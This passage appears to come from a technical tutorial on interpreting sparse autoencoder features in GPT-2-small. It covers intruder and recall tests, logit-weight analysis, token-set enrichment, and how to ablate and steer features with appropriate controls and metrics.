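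This protects against reading too much into a few snippets, but both halves still come from the same kind of writing. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. They divided the sentences in each of four datasets into five groups by a neuron's activation, and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of the neuron and word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs had a consistent trend in all four datasets. Such agreement would almost never happen by chance, so some of these relationships were real, but most of the trends found in any one dataset did not hold across all four.

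Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of corpus made little difference to description scores for Gemma 2 9B features. The median detection score was 0.74 on one large collection and 0.76 on another. Both are broad mixtures of text, so switching from web pages to novels or source code may make more difference. Repeating the ten-group sample on a few thousand passages of fiction and a few thousand of code would be a sensible check for Bloom's dictionaries. They were trained only on OpenWebText, so they may reconstruct such text less well, which could partly explain a change in a feature's behaviour.

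### Recall on generated text

Language models can write as many examples of a concept as a researcher needs, even if the concept is rare in a corpus. The researcher can give the model a description of a feature and check whether the feature fires on the texts it writes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions, and the feature did not fire on any of the texts. Texts written from a narrower description, which mentioned the programming language Dart, produced high activations. Another feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, rather than to third-person singular verbs as had been supposed.

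In these cases the recall was low because the descriptions were wrong or too broad. Low recall can also mean that the feature itself has gaps, and a test based on a description can't easily distinguish the two causes.

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the feature's description. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating snippets, the ten strongest and five sampled with a preference for higher activations, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In early trials, adding a description to the prompt made the feature less likely to fire on the new texts, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

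The main experiment used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

Ten texts per feature is a small sample. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the texts were independent, about 44 features would still fire on half or fewer of their texts by chance. Some of the 82 may therefore be ordinary features with an unlucky sample. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23, because fewer than one in 10,000 such features would score that low.

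The generated texts could also have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared some of them with the original snippets without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

The researchers excluded from the test any feature that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or that often stopped firing when they shortened the snippets. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAE, and those that remained are probably simpler than average. The 15 snippets also lean towards strong activations, so a feature could score perfectly by firing on every text that resembles its top examples, even if half of its activity were on something else. The method would work on GPT-2-small, but the published results are for other models.

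### Finding the intruder

Another test checks whether a feature's examples share a recognisable pattern, without requiring anyone to describe it. Paulo and Belrose show a reader five snippets with certain tokens marked. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the reader has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which does not activate it. A random guess is right 20% of the time. Readers are harder to fool with imaginary patterns in this test than in the BERT experiment, where annotators could report a pattern in any list.

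The researchers used SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a model about the size of GPT-2-small, and acted as the human readers. They found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's results put the features in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85), so a language model can stand in for the human reader.

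The intruder was harder to identify among weakly activating examples than among strongly activating ones, but accuracy was still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even at the lowest activation level, so a feature's weak activations are not always noise. The intruder was an ordinary text that activated other features, rather than one that closely resembled the four examples. A high score therefore doesn't show exactly what the examples share or how often the feature fails to activate on similar texts.

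Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five snippets activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, picking out that snippet would be close to impossible. With four snippets from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. With four weak snippets and one strong one, it did so only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the strong snippet looked like the clearest example of the feature, so Llama picked one of the weak ones.

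## Which next tokens a feature directly promotes

Activating examples show when a feature fires but not how it affects the model's predictions. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by GPT-2-small's output matrix shows which next tokens the feature directly makes more or less likely. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on text, but it leaves out any effects the feature has through later layers.

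### From a decoder direction to two lists

The output matrix W_U has a row u_t of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens. Leaving aside the final normalisation for now, the logit of token t is the dot product of u_t with the residual stream after the last block. A firing feature adds a_j d_j to the stream. If later blocks ignore this addition, it reaches the output unchanged and shifts the logit of t by

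a_j (u_t · d_j)

The part in brackets is the feature's logit weight on t, and W_U d_j gives the weights for all tokens at once. In the earlier two-dimensional example, feature 2 had the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 1.5. If the row of W_U for " you" is (1, 1), the logit weight is 1.4 and the feature adds 2.1 to the logit. For a token with the row (1, −1), the weight is −0.2 and the feature lowers the logit by 0.3.

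Neuronpedia lists the ten tokens with the highest weights as "positive logits" and the ten with the lowest as "negative logits". It describes one feature as "superlatives and extremes, particularly focusing on size or importance". The feature's positive list includes " reason" (1.22), " downside" (1.19) and " caveat" (1.16), all of which could follow "the biggest". Its negative list starts with "renheit" (−0.77) and "ipel" (−0.75), which have no obvious theme. Bloom and Lin (2024) note in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* that a feature's positive and negative lists are rarely both interpretable.

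A token with a positive weight can still become less likely when the feature fires, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the only two plausible next tokens have weights of 1.0 and 0.4, the second becomes less likely because its logit rises by less.

### What the weights leave out

Before multiplying by the output matrix, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies learned constants to each number. A tool can build the subtraction and the learned scaling into the output matrix in advance, but σ depends on everything in the stream at that token. The feature's direct effect on a logit is its activation times its logit weight, divided by σ. With an activation of 10 and a weight of 1.2, the feature adds 2.4 to the logit if σ is 5 but only 0.6 if σ is 20. Dividing by σ doesn't change the order of the tokens,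 so the lists are still useful, but the numbers beside the tokens are not changes in logits.

The feature also affects σ. Adding a large vector to the residual stream can raise σ and shrink every other contribution to the logits, so a feature with almost equal weights on all tokens could still make the model less confident.

Leaving out the later blocks is a bigger omission. A layer-8 feature has four blocks after it, where an attention head could copy its contribution to another position or an MLP could respond by promoting completely different tokens. Measuring the total effect requires intervening on the feature.

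Applying the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the model is called the logit lens. Nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, using the whole residual stream of the largest GPT-2. The middle layers often gave sensible predictions that later layers revised. For instance, after "model with 175", an intermediate prediction was "million", but the final prediction was a comma.

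### Predicting a token or detecting it

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so the vector that enters the residual stream when the model reads a token is also the vector used to score that token at the output. A feature that detects a token from its embedding will therefore tend to have a high logit weight on the same token.

The layer-0 "Heath" feature has a high logit weight on " Heath" because the SAE needs a direction close to that token's embedding to reconstruct its input. The weight is not evidence that the feature predicts the name, since the feature fires on "Heath", which seldom follows itself.

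This should matter less in later layers. nostalgebraist found that after the first block, the residual stream already resembled the final prediction more than the input. But the current token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among about 50,000 possible next tokens, and the word "plasma" stayed much more visible than most.

A simple check is to compare the tokens a feature fires on with the tokens it promotes. The superlatives feature seems to fire on one kind of word and promote another, so its positive list probably reflects a prediction. When the two sets of tokens are the same, logit weights can't distinguish prediction from detection.

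### Why doubling an activation squares the odds ratio

A feature's direct effect on a logit is proportional to its activation, but its effect on the odds between two tokens is exponential. For tokens A and B with logit weights ℓ_A and ℓ_B, the feature multiplies the odds of A against B by

exp( a_j (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) / σ )

Doubling a_j doubles the exponent, which squares the multiplier. Suppose σ is 10, " downside" has a weight of 1.19, and another token has a weight of 0.19:

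| Activation | Multiplier on the odds of " downside" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 7.39 |
| 50 | 148 |

If the odds were 1 to 20 without the feature, an activation of 10 makes them 2.7 to 20, and an activation of 20 makes them 7.4 to 20. Doubling the activation squares the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds.

This supports the argument that a feature's strong activations matter most, at least for its direct effect. This also magnifies errors in the activation. If an SAE with an L1 penalty gives an activation of 18 when the best value is 20, the multiplier is 6.05 instead of 7.39.

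### The shape of the whole distribution

The two lists on a feature's page cover 20 of 50,257 weights. Bloom and Lin looked at all the weights for features in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary. Most distributions were roughly bell-shaped, with a few outliers that often formed a recognisable group. To find the exceptions, they calculated three statistics for each feature:

- Standard deviation measures how widely the weights spread.
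- Skewness is the average of ((ℓ − mean) / standard deviation)³. It is positive when the longer tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side.
- Kurtosis is the average of the same quantity to the fourth power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few weights are extreme.

The number of tokens a feature affects has a large influence on these statistics. The table shows invented features that shift some tokens by 1 and leave the rest at zero, with the most similar of Bloom and Lin's types:

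| Tokens shifted | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis | Most similar type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% up | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.2 | Partition |
| 10% up | 0.30 | 2.67 | 8.1 | Prediction |
| 0.1% up | 0.03 | 31.6 | 998 | Local context |
| 30% down | 0.46 | −0.87 | 1.8 | Suppression |

Partition features divide the vocabulary into two large groups. The clearest ones have two separate peaks, which correspond to whether the next token starts with a space and whether it has a capital letter. Prediction features promote a smaller class, such as digits, words in capitals or one form of verb. Local context features promote only a few tokens, and the most extreme seem to promote tokens that close a bracket or a quotation.

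Suppression features have a longer tail on the low side. Bloom and Lin are unsure whether these are a different kind of feature from partition features. Suppression features may be partition features that apply only in narrower contexts.

Three of the names come from Gurnee and colleagues' earlier paper on neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Their suppression neurons had high kurtosis, while Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis, so "suppression" refers to a different statistical pattern in each.

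Bloom and Lin did not set exact boundaries for the types or count how many features belong to each. They gave a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 for prediction features, but multiplying all of a feature's weights by a constant changes this number. Skewness and kurtosis stay the same, so they are safer for comparing weights from different tools.

### Testing a set of tokens

The statistics can show that a feature promotes an unusual group of tokens but not which group. For that, Bloom and Lin adapted a test that biologists use to find out whether a known set of genes is unusually active in a sample. Their token-set enrichment test has four steps:

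1. Choose sets of tokens that a feature might promote. Their sets included tokens starting with a space (33,135 tokens), tokens in all capitals (2,775), "-ing" verbs (1,873), and the 300 most common American names for girls and for boys.
2. For each feature, rank the whole vocabulary by logit weight. Go down the ranking from the top, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. A high peak means that the set's members are concentrated near the top.
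3. Plot the scores of all the features for each set and look for outliers.
4. For each outlier, plot the logit weights of tokens inside and outside the set separately, and read the tokens that don't fit.

Suppose the vocabulary has eight tokens, two of them in the set. In the standard version of the test, each member adds 1/2 to the running total and each other token subtracts 1/6, so the total always ends at zero. If the members rank first and third, the total peaks at 0.83. If they rank fourth and eighth, it never rises above zero and falls as low as −0.5.

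The test uses every token's rank, so it can detect a small shift across thousands of tokens that a top-ten list would not show. But it can only find sets that someone thought to include. Sets can also overlap. For example, feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which are often the same word.

Step 4 can reveal errors in the sets. Feature 5382 had the highest score for "-ing" verbs, but the set included a few words with low weights, such as " Viking" and "String", which the labelling software had mistaken for verbs.

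Bloom and Lin ran the test on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, about a fifth of the dictionary. This selection would exclude most suppression features. They didn't calculate statistical significance. Testing 5,000 features against five sets gives 25,000 scores, so about 250 would pass a 1% significance threshold by chance even if no feature favoured any set. A high score is best treated as a reason to look more closely at a feature.

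### Three layer-8 features

Feature 4467 promotes tokens without a leading space. Bloom and Lin found this pattern when they separated the feature's logit weights by whether the token starts with a space. Its top tokens, "nor" (1.32), "facebook" (1.22) and "sorry" (1.19), seem otherwise unrelated. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of the feature, "paragraph separators that come in pairs" and "numerical values or dates within the text".

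All ten promoted tokens lack a leading space, and all ten suppressed tokens, such as " Clause" and " Coalition", have one. About a third of the vocabulary lacks a leading space, so ten randomly chosen tokens would all lack one only about twice in 100,000 tries.

This could also fit the first description, because the first token after a line break normally has no leading space. But the top tokens are all lowercase and most paragraphs start with a capital, so the line-break explanation is probably incomplete.

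The full distribution for feature 89 shows raised weights for many kinds of all-capital tokens, but the top ten tokens suggest a narrower pattern. Neuronpedia lists " WA" (1.35), " HI" (1.32), " MI" (1.32) and " FL" (1.31) first, so a reader might conclude that the feature promotes abbreviations of US states. Bloom and Lin initially read the list as two-letter capitalised tokens with a leading space, though it also includes " SEA" and " NET".

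The activating texts somewhat supported the broader reading. The feature seemed to improve predictions just before text in capitals, including text that didn't consist only of two-letter tokens. Both of Neuronpedia's descriptions are about numerical values and don't mention capitals. They might describe when the feature fires but not what it promotes.

When Bloom and Lin compared scores for girls' and boys' names, feature 18206 stood out for girls' names and feature 2896, a later worked case, for boys' names. The set of girls' names included only the 300 most common, but many of feature 18206's highest-weighted tokens outside it were also girls' names, such as " Nicole" and " Louise". In this case the test identified the right category even though the set was incomplete.

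The feature often fires on female names, and especially strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokenizer has split. GPT-2 represents " Carol" as one token but " Carole" as " Car" and "ole". The feature fires on " Carol" and on the "ole" in " Carole", but not on "ole" by itself, so GPT-2-small has combined information from the two pieces by layer 8.

It is less clear that the feature predicts girls' names. It fires on the same kind of word that it promotes, and a first name is more often followed by a surname or a verb than by another first name. The high weights may come from the shared embedding, as with "Heath". Bloom and Lin also considered this possibility and left the question open.

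### Descriptions written from output tokens

A language model (the explainer) can describe a feature from the tokens it promotes instead of the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model being studied runs on 32 short random texts, then gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Its results therefore include the effects of later blocks.

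Each description was scored with two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five than on the second five. If the feature fires on none of the sentences, the description fails.

In the output test, the model under study generates one set of texts with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. A judge reads the feature's description and picks the set that matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

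The main results are for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but the appendix includes GPT-2-small. The features came from OpenAI's TopK dictionaries, not Bloom's. For the residual-stream dictionaries with about 32,000 features each, the pass rates were as follows, with margins of error of about two percentage points:

| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 44.4% | 44.1% |
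| VocabProj | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three sources together | 60.4% | 47.2% |

On Gemma 2's residual stream, VocabProj clearly outperformed activating texts on the output test, 56.5% to 49.2%. On GPT-2-small's residual stream, the three methods were effectively tied. The paper suggests that the GPT-2-small results are noisier because the model is small and less capable. For the MLP dictionaries, VocabProj scored 38.3% on the output test and activating texts scored 34.0%, which is close to guessing.

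Combining the sources helped much more clearly on the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that some of this benefit may come from longer descriptions, which give the sentence-writing model more words that might activate the feature. Even so, it makes sense to show an explainer both the activating texts and the promoted tokens.

A feature's activating texts and logit weights can provide complementary evidence about what it does. One feature in the paper fires on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Among 100 Gemma 2 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the two sources gave similar descriptions for 41. For 23, each description covered a different part of what the feature does, and for another 23, the description from the logit weights was more general. The other 13 pairs had no clear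 relation.

Output tokens can also help activate features that seem dead. For Gemma 2 features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's text, researchers built prompts from the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text token and one other token.

One could try the same on feature 4096 in Bloom's layer-2 dictionary, which never fired on Neuronpedia's text but promotes "anches". If it fired on such a short, artificial prompt, it would not be completely dead, but we would still know little about its role in normal text.

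### Characterising features from weights alone

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) characterise features using only the weights of the SAE and the model. They multiply the decoder direction by the output matrix, and they also estimate which tokens activate the feature by multiplying the encoder vector by the input embeddings. They studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 but not GPT-2.

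One study calls a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its weight is concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens. By this definition, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic on the output side. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. For the 9B model, looser thresholds gave up to 50.5% and stricter ones as little as 10.0%. The pattern across layers was more stable: rates were high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end.

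In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers were semantic on the output side, but more than 50% were in the last layer. On the input side, the share started high and fell quickly. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 each use the same embeddings for input and output, but Llama 3.1 8B does not. Llama's low output rate in early layers is what one would expect if shared embeddings make many early features in Gemma 2 appear to predict tokens that they only detect. The models differ in other ways too, but the result is a good reason to be cautious about the tokens that features appear to promote in GPT-2-small's early dictionaries.

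A feature with no readable token list may still have a specific function. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder directions by the weights that determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. In Gemma 2 9B, 53.8% of features would make at least one head concentrate its attention on a few other features, compared with 9.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These are rough estimates because the calculation makes every feature in the dictionary compete for attention at once, which never happens on real text.

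To check how features affect the output, Liu and Deng removed semantic features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the texts that activated them most. The median change in the logit of a feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1 in each layer tested. Removing a non-semantic feature at the same position changed that logit by about 0.02 to 0.13.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The features in each pair had decoder directions of similar length but not necessarily similar activations. The semantic feature was at its strongest, while the other feature only had to be active, so removing the other feature may have subtracted much less from the residual stream.

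## How to ablate a feature and measure the effect

Ablation measures a feature's effect on the model's predictions, including the effect through later blocks, which logit weights leave out. A researcher runs GPT-2-small twice on the same text, once normally and once with the feature's contribution removed, and compares the predictions. The runs are otherwise identical, so any change in the predictions comes from removing that contribution.

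### The procedure

For feature j in a dictionary that reads the residual stream, the steps are:

1. Run the prompt through the model. Save the predictions, along with the vector x at the hook point for every token.
2. Run the SAE's encoder on each x to get the feature's activation a_j on that token.
3. Run the prompt again, and at the hook point replace x with x − a_j d_j at the chosen positions.
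4. Let the remaining blocks, the final normalisation and the output matrix run as usual on the edited vectors.
5. Compare the new predictions with the saved ones.

For a feature from Bloom's layer-8 dictionary, the outputs of blocks 0 to 7 are identical in both runs, while the edit changes the outputs of blocks 8 to 11. The result therefore combines the feature's direct effect on the logits with all of its indirect effects through those later blocks.

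The activation and the decoder direction have to be on matching scales. Some tools rescale every decoder direction to length 1, and some dictionaries rescale the model's activations before encoding them. To account for this, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, multiply the activation by the unscaled decoder direction and by the dictionary's scaling factor if it has one. Running step 3 with nothing subtracted is also a useful check. If the predictions differ from the saved ones by more than rounding error, the code that edits the stream has a bug.

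### Keeping the error term

The subtraction in step 3 leaves the SAE's error term in place. Since x = x̂ + ε, the edited vector is

x − a_j d_j = (x̂ − a_j d_j) + ε

The part in brackets is the reconstruction without feature j. Setting the activation to zero, decoding, and adding ε back therefore gives the same vector as subtracting a_j d_j from x.

Setting the activation to zero, decoding, and passing the result to the next block without adding ε removes the error term as well as the feature. In the earlier two-dimensional example, x was (4, 2), feature 2 contributed (0.9, 1.2), and the error term was (0.1, 0.8). Ablating only the feature gives (3.1, 0.8). Without ε, the result is (3, 0), so the ablation removes (1, 2) from the stream instead of (0.9, 1.2).

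In GPT-2-small, the damage from replacing x with its reconstruction can easily be larger than the effect of the feature. The reconstruction from Bloom's layer-8 dictionary raises the average loss by about 0.15 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) even with no feature ablated. That increase would mask the effect of a feature that changes a prediction by 0.03 nats.

One remedy is to use the reconstruction in both runs, comparing x̂ with x̂ − a_j d_j, so that the two inputs differ only by the feature. However, this measures the feature's effect in a model that lacks the error term, x − x̂. That term may hold part of the same concept, or information that a later block combines with the feature, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in the intact model. Subtracting a_j d_j from x instead avoids this problem and is just as easy.

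The right way to check that the ablation worked is to confirm that the old and new vectors differ by exactly a_j d_j. Running the encoder on the edited vector is a poor check, because ablation removes what the feature added to the reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the feature's activation will then be zero. In the two-dimensional example, the edited vector (3.1, 0.8) still gives feature 2 an activation of 0.3, because the error term contains some of what feature 2's encoder responds to. Feature 1's activation also falls from 2 to 1.1, because feature 2's decoder direction overlaps with feature 1's encoder vector.

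### Zero, mean or resampled activations

Zero is only one possible replacement for the activation. With a reference value r, the edited vector is

x + (r − a_j) d_j

| Type of ablation | Reference value r | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the feature's contribution matters at all |
| Mean | The feature's average activation over a set of prompts | Whether it matters that the feature is more or less active than usual |
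| Resampled | The feature's activation in another prompt | Whether it matters that the feature has this prompt's activation and not the other's |

Zero is a natural ablation value for an SAE feature because the feature's activation is already zero on most tokens. But an attention head's output is rarely all zeros, so setting it to zero can put the model in an unusual state.

Mean ablation also changes tokens on which the feature does not fire. If a feature has an activation of 10 on 5% of tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.5. Mean ablation reduces the activation from 10 to 0.5 on the firing tokens and raises it from 0 to 0.5 on the other 95%. This makes little sense for a rare feature on ordinary text, but it is more useful within a single task, where a feature may fire on every prompt because of their shared wording. Guo and colleagues use the feature's mean over prompts from the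 same task, which preserves what the prompts have in common.

The result of resampling depends on which prompt supplies the replacement activation. Layer-8 feature 2896 fires on 0.711% of tokens, so an activation taken from a random token would be zero more than 99% of the time, making the test almost the same as zero ablation. Taking the activation from the matching word in a minimal pair gives a more informative test. For example, a researcher could replace the feature's activation on "button" in a story with its activation on "button" in an instruction, then check whether the model continues the story as if it were a set of instructions.

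### Which positions and prompts

Editing only the last token tests whether the feature's contribution there affects the next prediction. It misses any effect the feature has through earlier tokens. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a feature might activate on the second "John" but not on "to". Attention heads in later blocks can carry its contribution forward, so removing it at the second "John" could change the prediction after "to", while editing only "to" would have no effect.

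Guo and colleagues examined 46 pairs of features and tasks in GPT-2, using Bloom's dictionary for the residual stream before block 6. In 15 of these pairs, the feature never fired on the last token, but they estimated that ablating it at every token would still have a noticeable effect.

The usual choice is to ablate the feature at every position. Guo and colleagues leave out the first position, which is sensible in GPT-2-small because the vector there is unusually large. If the feature matters, ablating it at one position at a time can show where its effect comes from. These separate effects may not add up to the total effect, since later blocks can respond to several edits at once.

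Zero ablation has exactly zero effect if the feature doesn't fire anywhere in the prompt, because when a_j = 0 the edited vector equals x, regardless of the feature's decoder direction. A result of zero can therefore mean that the feature was inactive or that it was active but made no difference. Recording the activation next to each result distinguishes the two cases.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) chose 71 features of a Pythia-410M dictionary using 18 contexts, then ablated them in 18 new ones. Fourteen never fired in the new contexts, so the ablations provided no evidence about them.

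The choice of prompts also changes the average effect. If a feature fires in 5% of prompts and ablating it changes the target's log-probability by −0.22 in each, the average over all prompts is −0.011. Reporting both figures, along with the share of prompts on which the feature fires, helps separate what the feature does when it is active from how much the model depends on it overall.

### Measuring the change

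Let p(t) be the probability of token t in the normal run and p′(t) its probability after ablation, and let ℓ and ℓ′ be the corresponding logits. Four measures are in common use:

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | log p′(t) − log p(t) | Does the feature make token t more likely? |
| Change in logit difference | [ℓ′(A) − ℓ′(B)] − [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] | Does the feature favour token A over token B? |
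| KL divergence | Σ_t p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) ) | How much does the feature affect the whole prediction? |
| Change in loss | log p(y) − log p′(y), where y is the token that actually comes next | Does the feature help to predict this text? |

The change in log-probability suits a hypothesis about a particular token. Logarithms make proportional changes comparable across prompts. For example, a fall in probability from 0.30 to 0.24 and a fall from 0.010 to 0.008 both change the log-probability by −0.22, because both cut the probability by a fifth. If the answer has more than one token, the researcher supplies its tokens one after another and adds up their log-probabilities. For the name " Carole", that means the log-probability of " Car" plus that of "ole" after " Car".

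Logit difference ignores anything that affects both tokens equally. On the indirect-object task, a feature that promotes all names equally would leave the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, even if it were the reason the model predicts a name. This makes the metric useful for studying how the model chooses between the two people, but poorly suited to testing whether the feature promotes names.

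KL divergence can be measured without choosing tokens in advance, so it can detect effects nobody expected. But it has no sign and doesn't show which tokens changed. It is also positive for almost any edit, including a random one, so a KL value is hard to interpret without a control.

The change in loss is the most relevant measure of whether the feature is useful to GPT-2-small on ordinary text. It varies a lot from token to token, and it can be negative if the feature was pushing the model towards a wrong answer. If the next token were sampled from the model's original predicted distribution, the average change in loss would equal the KL divergence.

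Some studies measure the model's behaviour instead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated a layer-8 feature at every position of their indirect-object prompts and counted how often GPT-2-small then generated the right name. The count is easy to understand, but it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely, so an ablation could cut the correct name's probability by a fifth on every prompt without changing the count.

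Two features can have equally large effects but push the predictions in different directions. To compare the effects, let the vectors δ and δ′ be the changes in the model's output from the first and second ablations, and calculate ‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖². *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to test whether matching features from two training runs of an SAE do the same thing in an image model. An identical effect scores 0. An effect in the same direction but half the size scores 0.25, the highest value that counts as a match. The same comparison on GPT-2-small's logits would show whether a feature's counterpart in another dictionary has the same role.

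### An invented example

In an invented example, the prompt is "We are grateful for your" and the feature is for expressions of thanks. The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to " help", 0.20 to " support" and 0.50 to all other tokens combined. The researcher ablates the thanks feature and, in a separate run, a control feature that is also active on the prompt.

| Token | Normal run | Thanks feature ablated | Control feature ablated |
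|---|---|---|---|
| " help" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| " support" | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| All others | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The measures, with "all others" treated as a single token for the KL divergence, come out as follows:

| Measure | Thanks feature | Control feature |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of " help" | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in logit difference, " help" minus " support" | −0.12 | −0.03 |
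| KL divergence | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| Change in loss if the text continues with " help" | +0.22 | +0.03 |

By the first measure, the thanks feature has six to seven times the effect of the control. The second measure is smaller because the feature also promotes " support", which cancels about half of its effect on " help". If the text had continued with one of the other tokens, ablating the thanks feature would have lowered the loss by 0.15 on average, because those tokens became more likely.

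The difference from the control shrinks after adjusting for the size of each edit. Suppose both decoder directions have length 1, and the activations are 20 for the thanks feature and 5 for the control. Ablating the thanks feature then removes a vector four times as long. Per unit of length, the effects on " help" are −0.011 and −0.007, so the thanks feature is only about 1.6 times as effective, and most of the apparent difference comes from how active each feature is.

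The effect of −0.22 is still real, and the total is the right measure of how much the feature contributes to this prediction. But showing that the feature is specifically about thanks requires a control with an edit of similar size.

### Controls

The size of an ablation over a whole prompt is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of its edits. If a feature has a decoder direction of length 1 and activations of 3 and 4 on two tokens, the size of its ablation is √(9 + 16) = 5. Around 65 features are active on an average token at layer 8, so there should usually be several controls whose ablations are about the same size as the tested feature's. Using many controls also gives a simple statistical test. If the feature were no different from 19 matched controls, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

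Random directions are a weaker control. The researcher subtracts a random vector of the same length at the same positions to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the predictions. But a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that matters to the prediction, so ablating nearly any real feature will have a larger effect. A stricter control subtracts the difference between the residual-stream vectors of two unrelated tokens, rescaled to the same length, because GPT-2-small's activations do at least vary along that direction.

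A third control is to measure tokens that the feature should not affect under the hypothesis. Their probabilities will change anyway, because all probabilities sum to 1. In the invented example, the combined probability of the other tokens rose from 0.50 to 0.58 only because " help" and " support" fell. The logit difference between two unrelated tokens, such as " Monday" and " Tuesday", avoids this problem and should barely change if the feature is only about thanks.

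The prompts need controls too. A random sample of the feature's activations will usually include some that don't fit its description. If ablation has much the same effect on those, the description is probably too narrow. Prompts that fit the description but don't activate the feature are evidence about recall, but they can't serve as controls here because zero ablation has no effect on them.

All of these comparisons are more convincing if the researcher writes down a prediction first. Otherwise the researcher can pick from 50,257 tokens after seeing the results, and almost any ablation will have lowered the probability of one that seems to fit the feature's description. A useful prediction names the prompts, the token, the direction of the change and the smallest change that would count. For example, a researcher might write, "On 50 new sentences of thanks where the feature fires, ablation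 will lower the log-probability of ' help' by at least 0.1 on average, and by more than any of 19 matched controls."

A feature should be tested on different prompts from those used to choose it, because picking the feature with the largest effect out of hundreds favours features that did well partly by luck. Guo and colleagues chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others, after removing ten that appeared in both sets. They also list which analyses they specified before seeing the outcomes and which they added later.

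Prompts made from one template are not independent. A hundred indirect-object prompts that differ only in the names may provide little more information than ten. It is safer to calculate the difference between the effects of ablating the feature and its control on each prompt, average these differences within each template, and treat the templates as the sample.

### Steering

Ablation can test a feature only where it fires. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the stream instead, so it works on any text:

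x′ = x + s d_j

The strength s can be negative, which pushes the stream the other way. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c on every token. They compute the error term, overwrite the activation, decode and add the error back, which is the same as

x′ = x + (c − a_j) d_j

Clamping a feature's activation to zero is zero ablation. Clamping it to another value removes its variation from token to token, while adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction keeps that variation.

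Ablation and steering can give different results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that, in an artificial model with known features, some SAE features never fired when their concept was present. Ablating them therefore did nothing, but adding their decoder directions changed the output in the expected way. This is possible because steering uses only the decoder.

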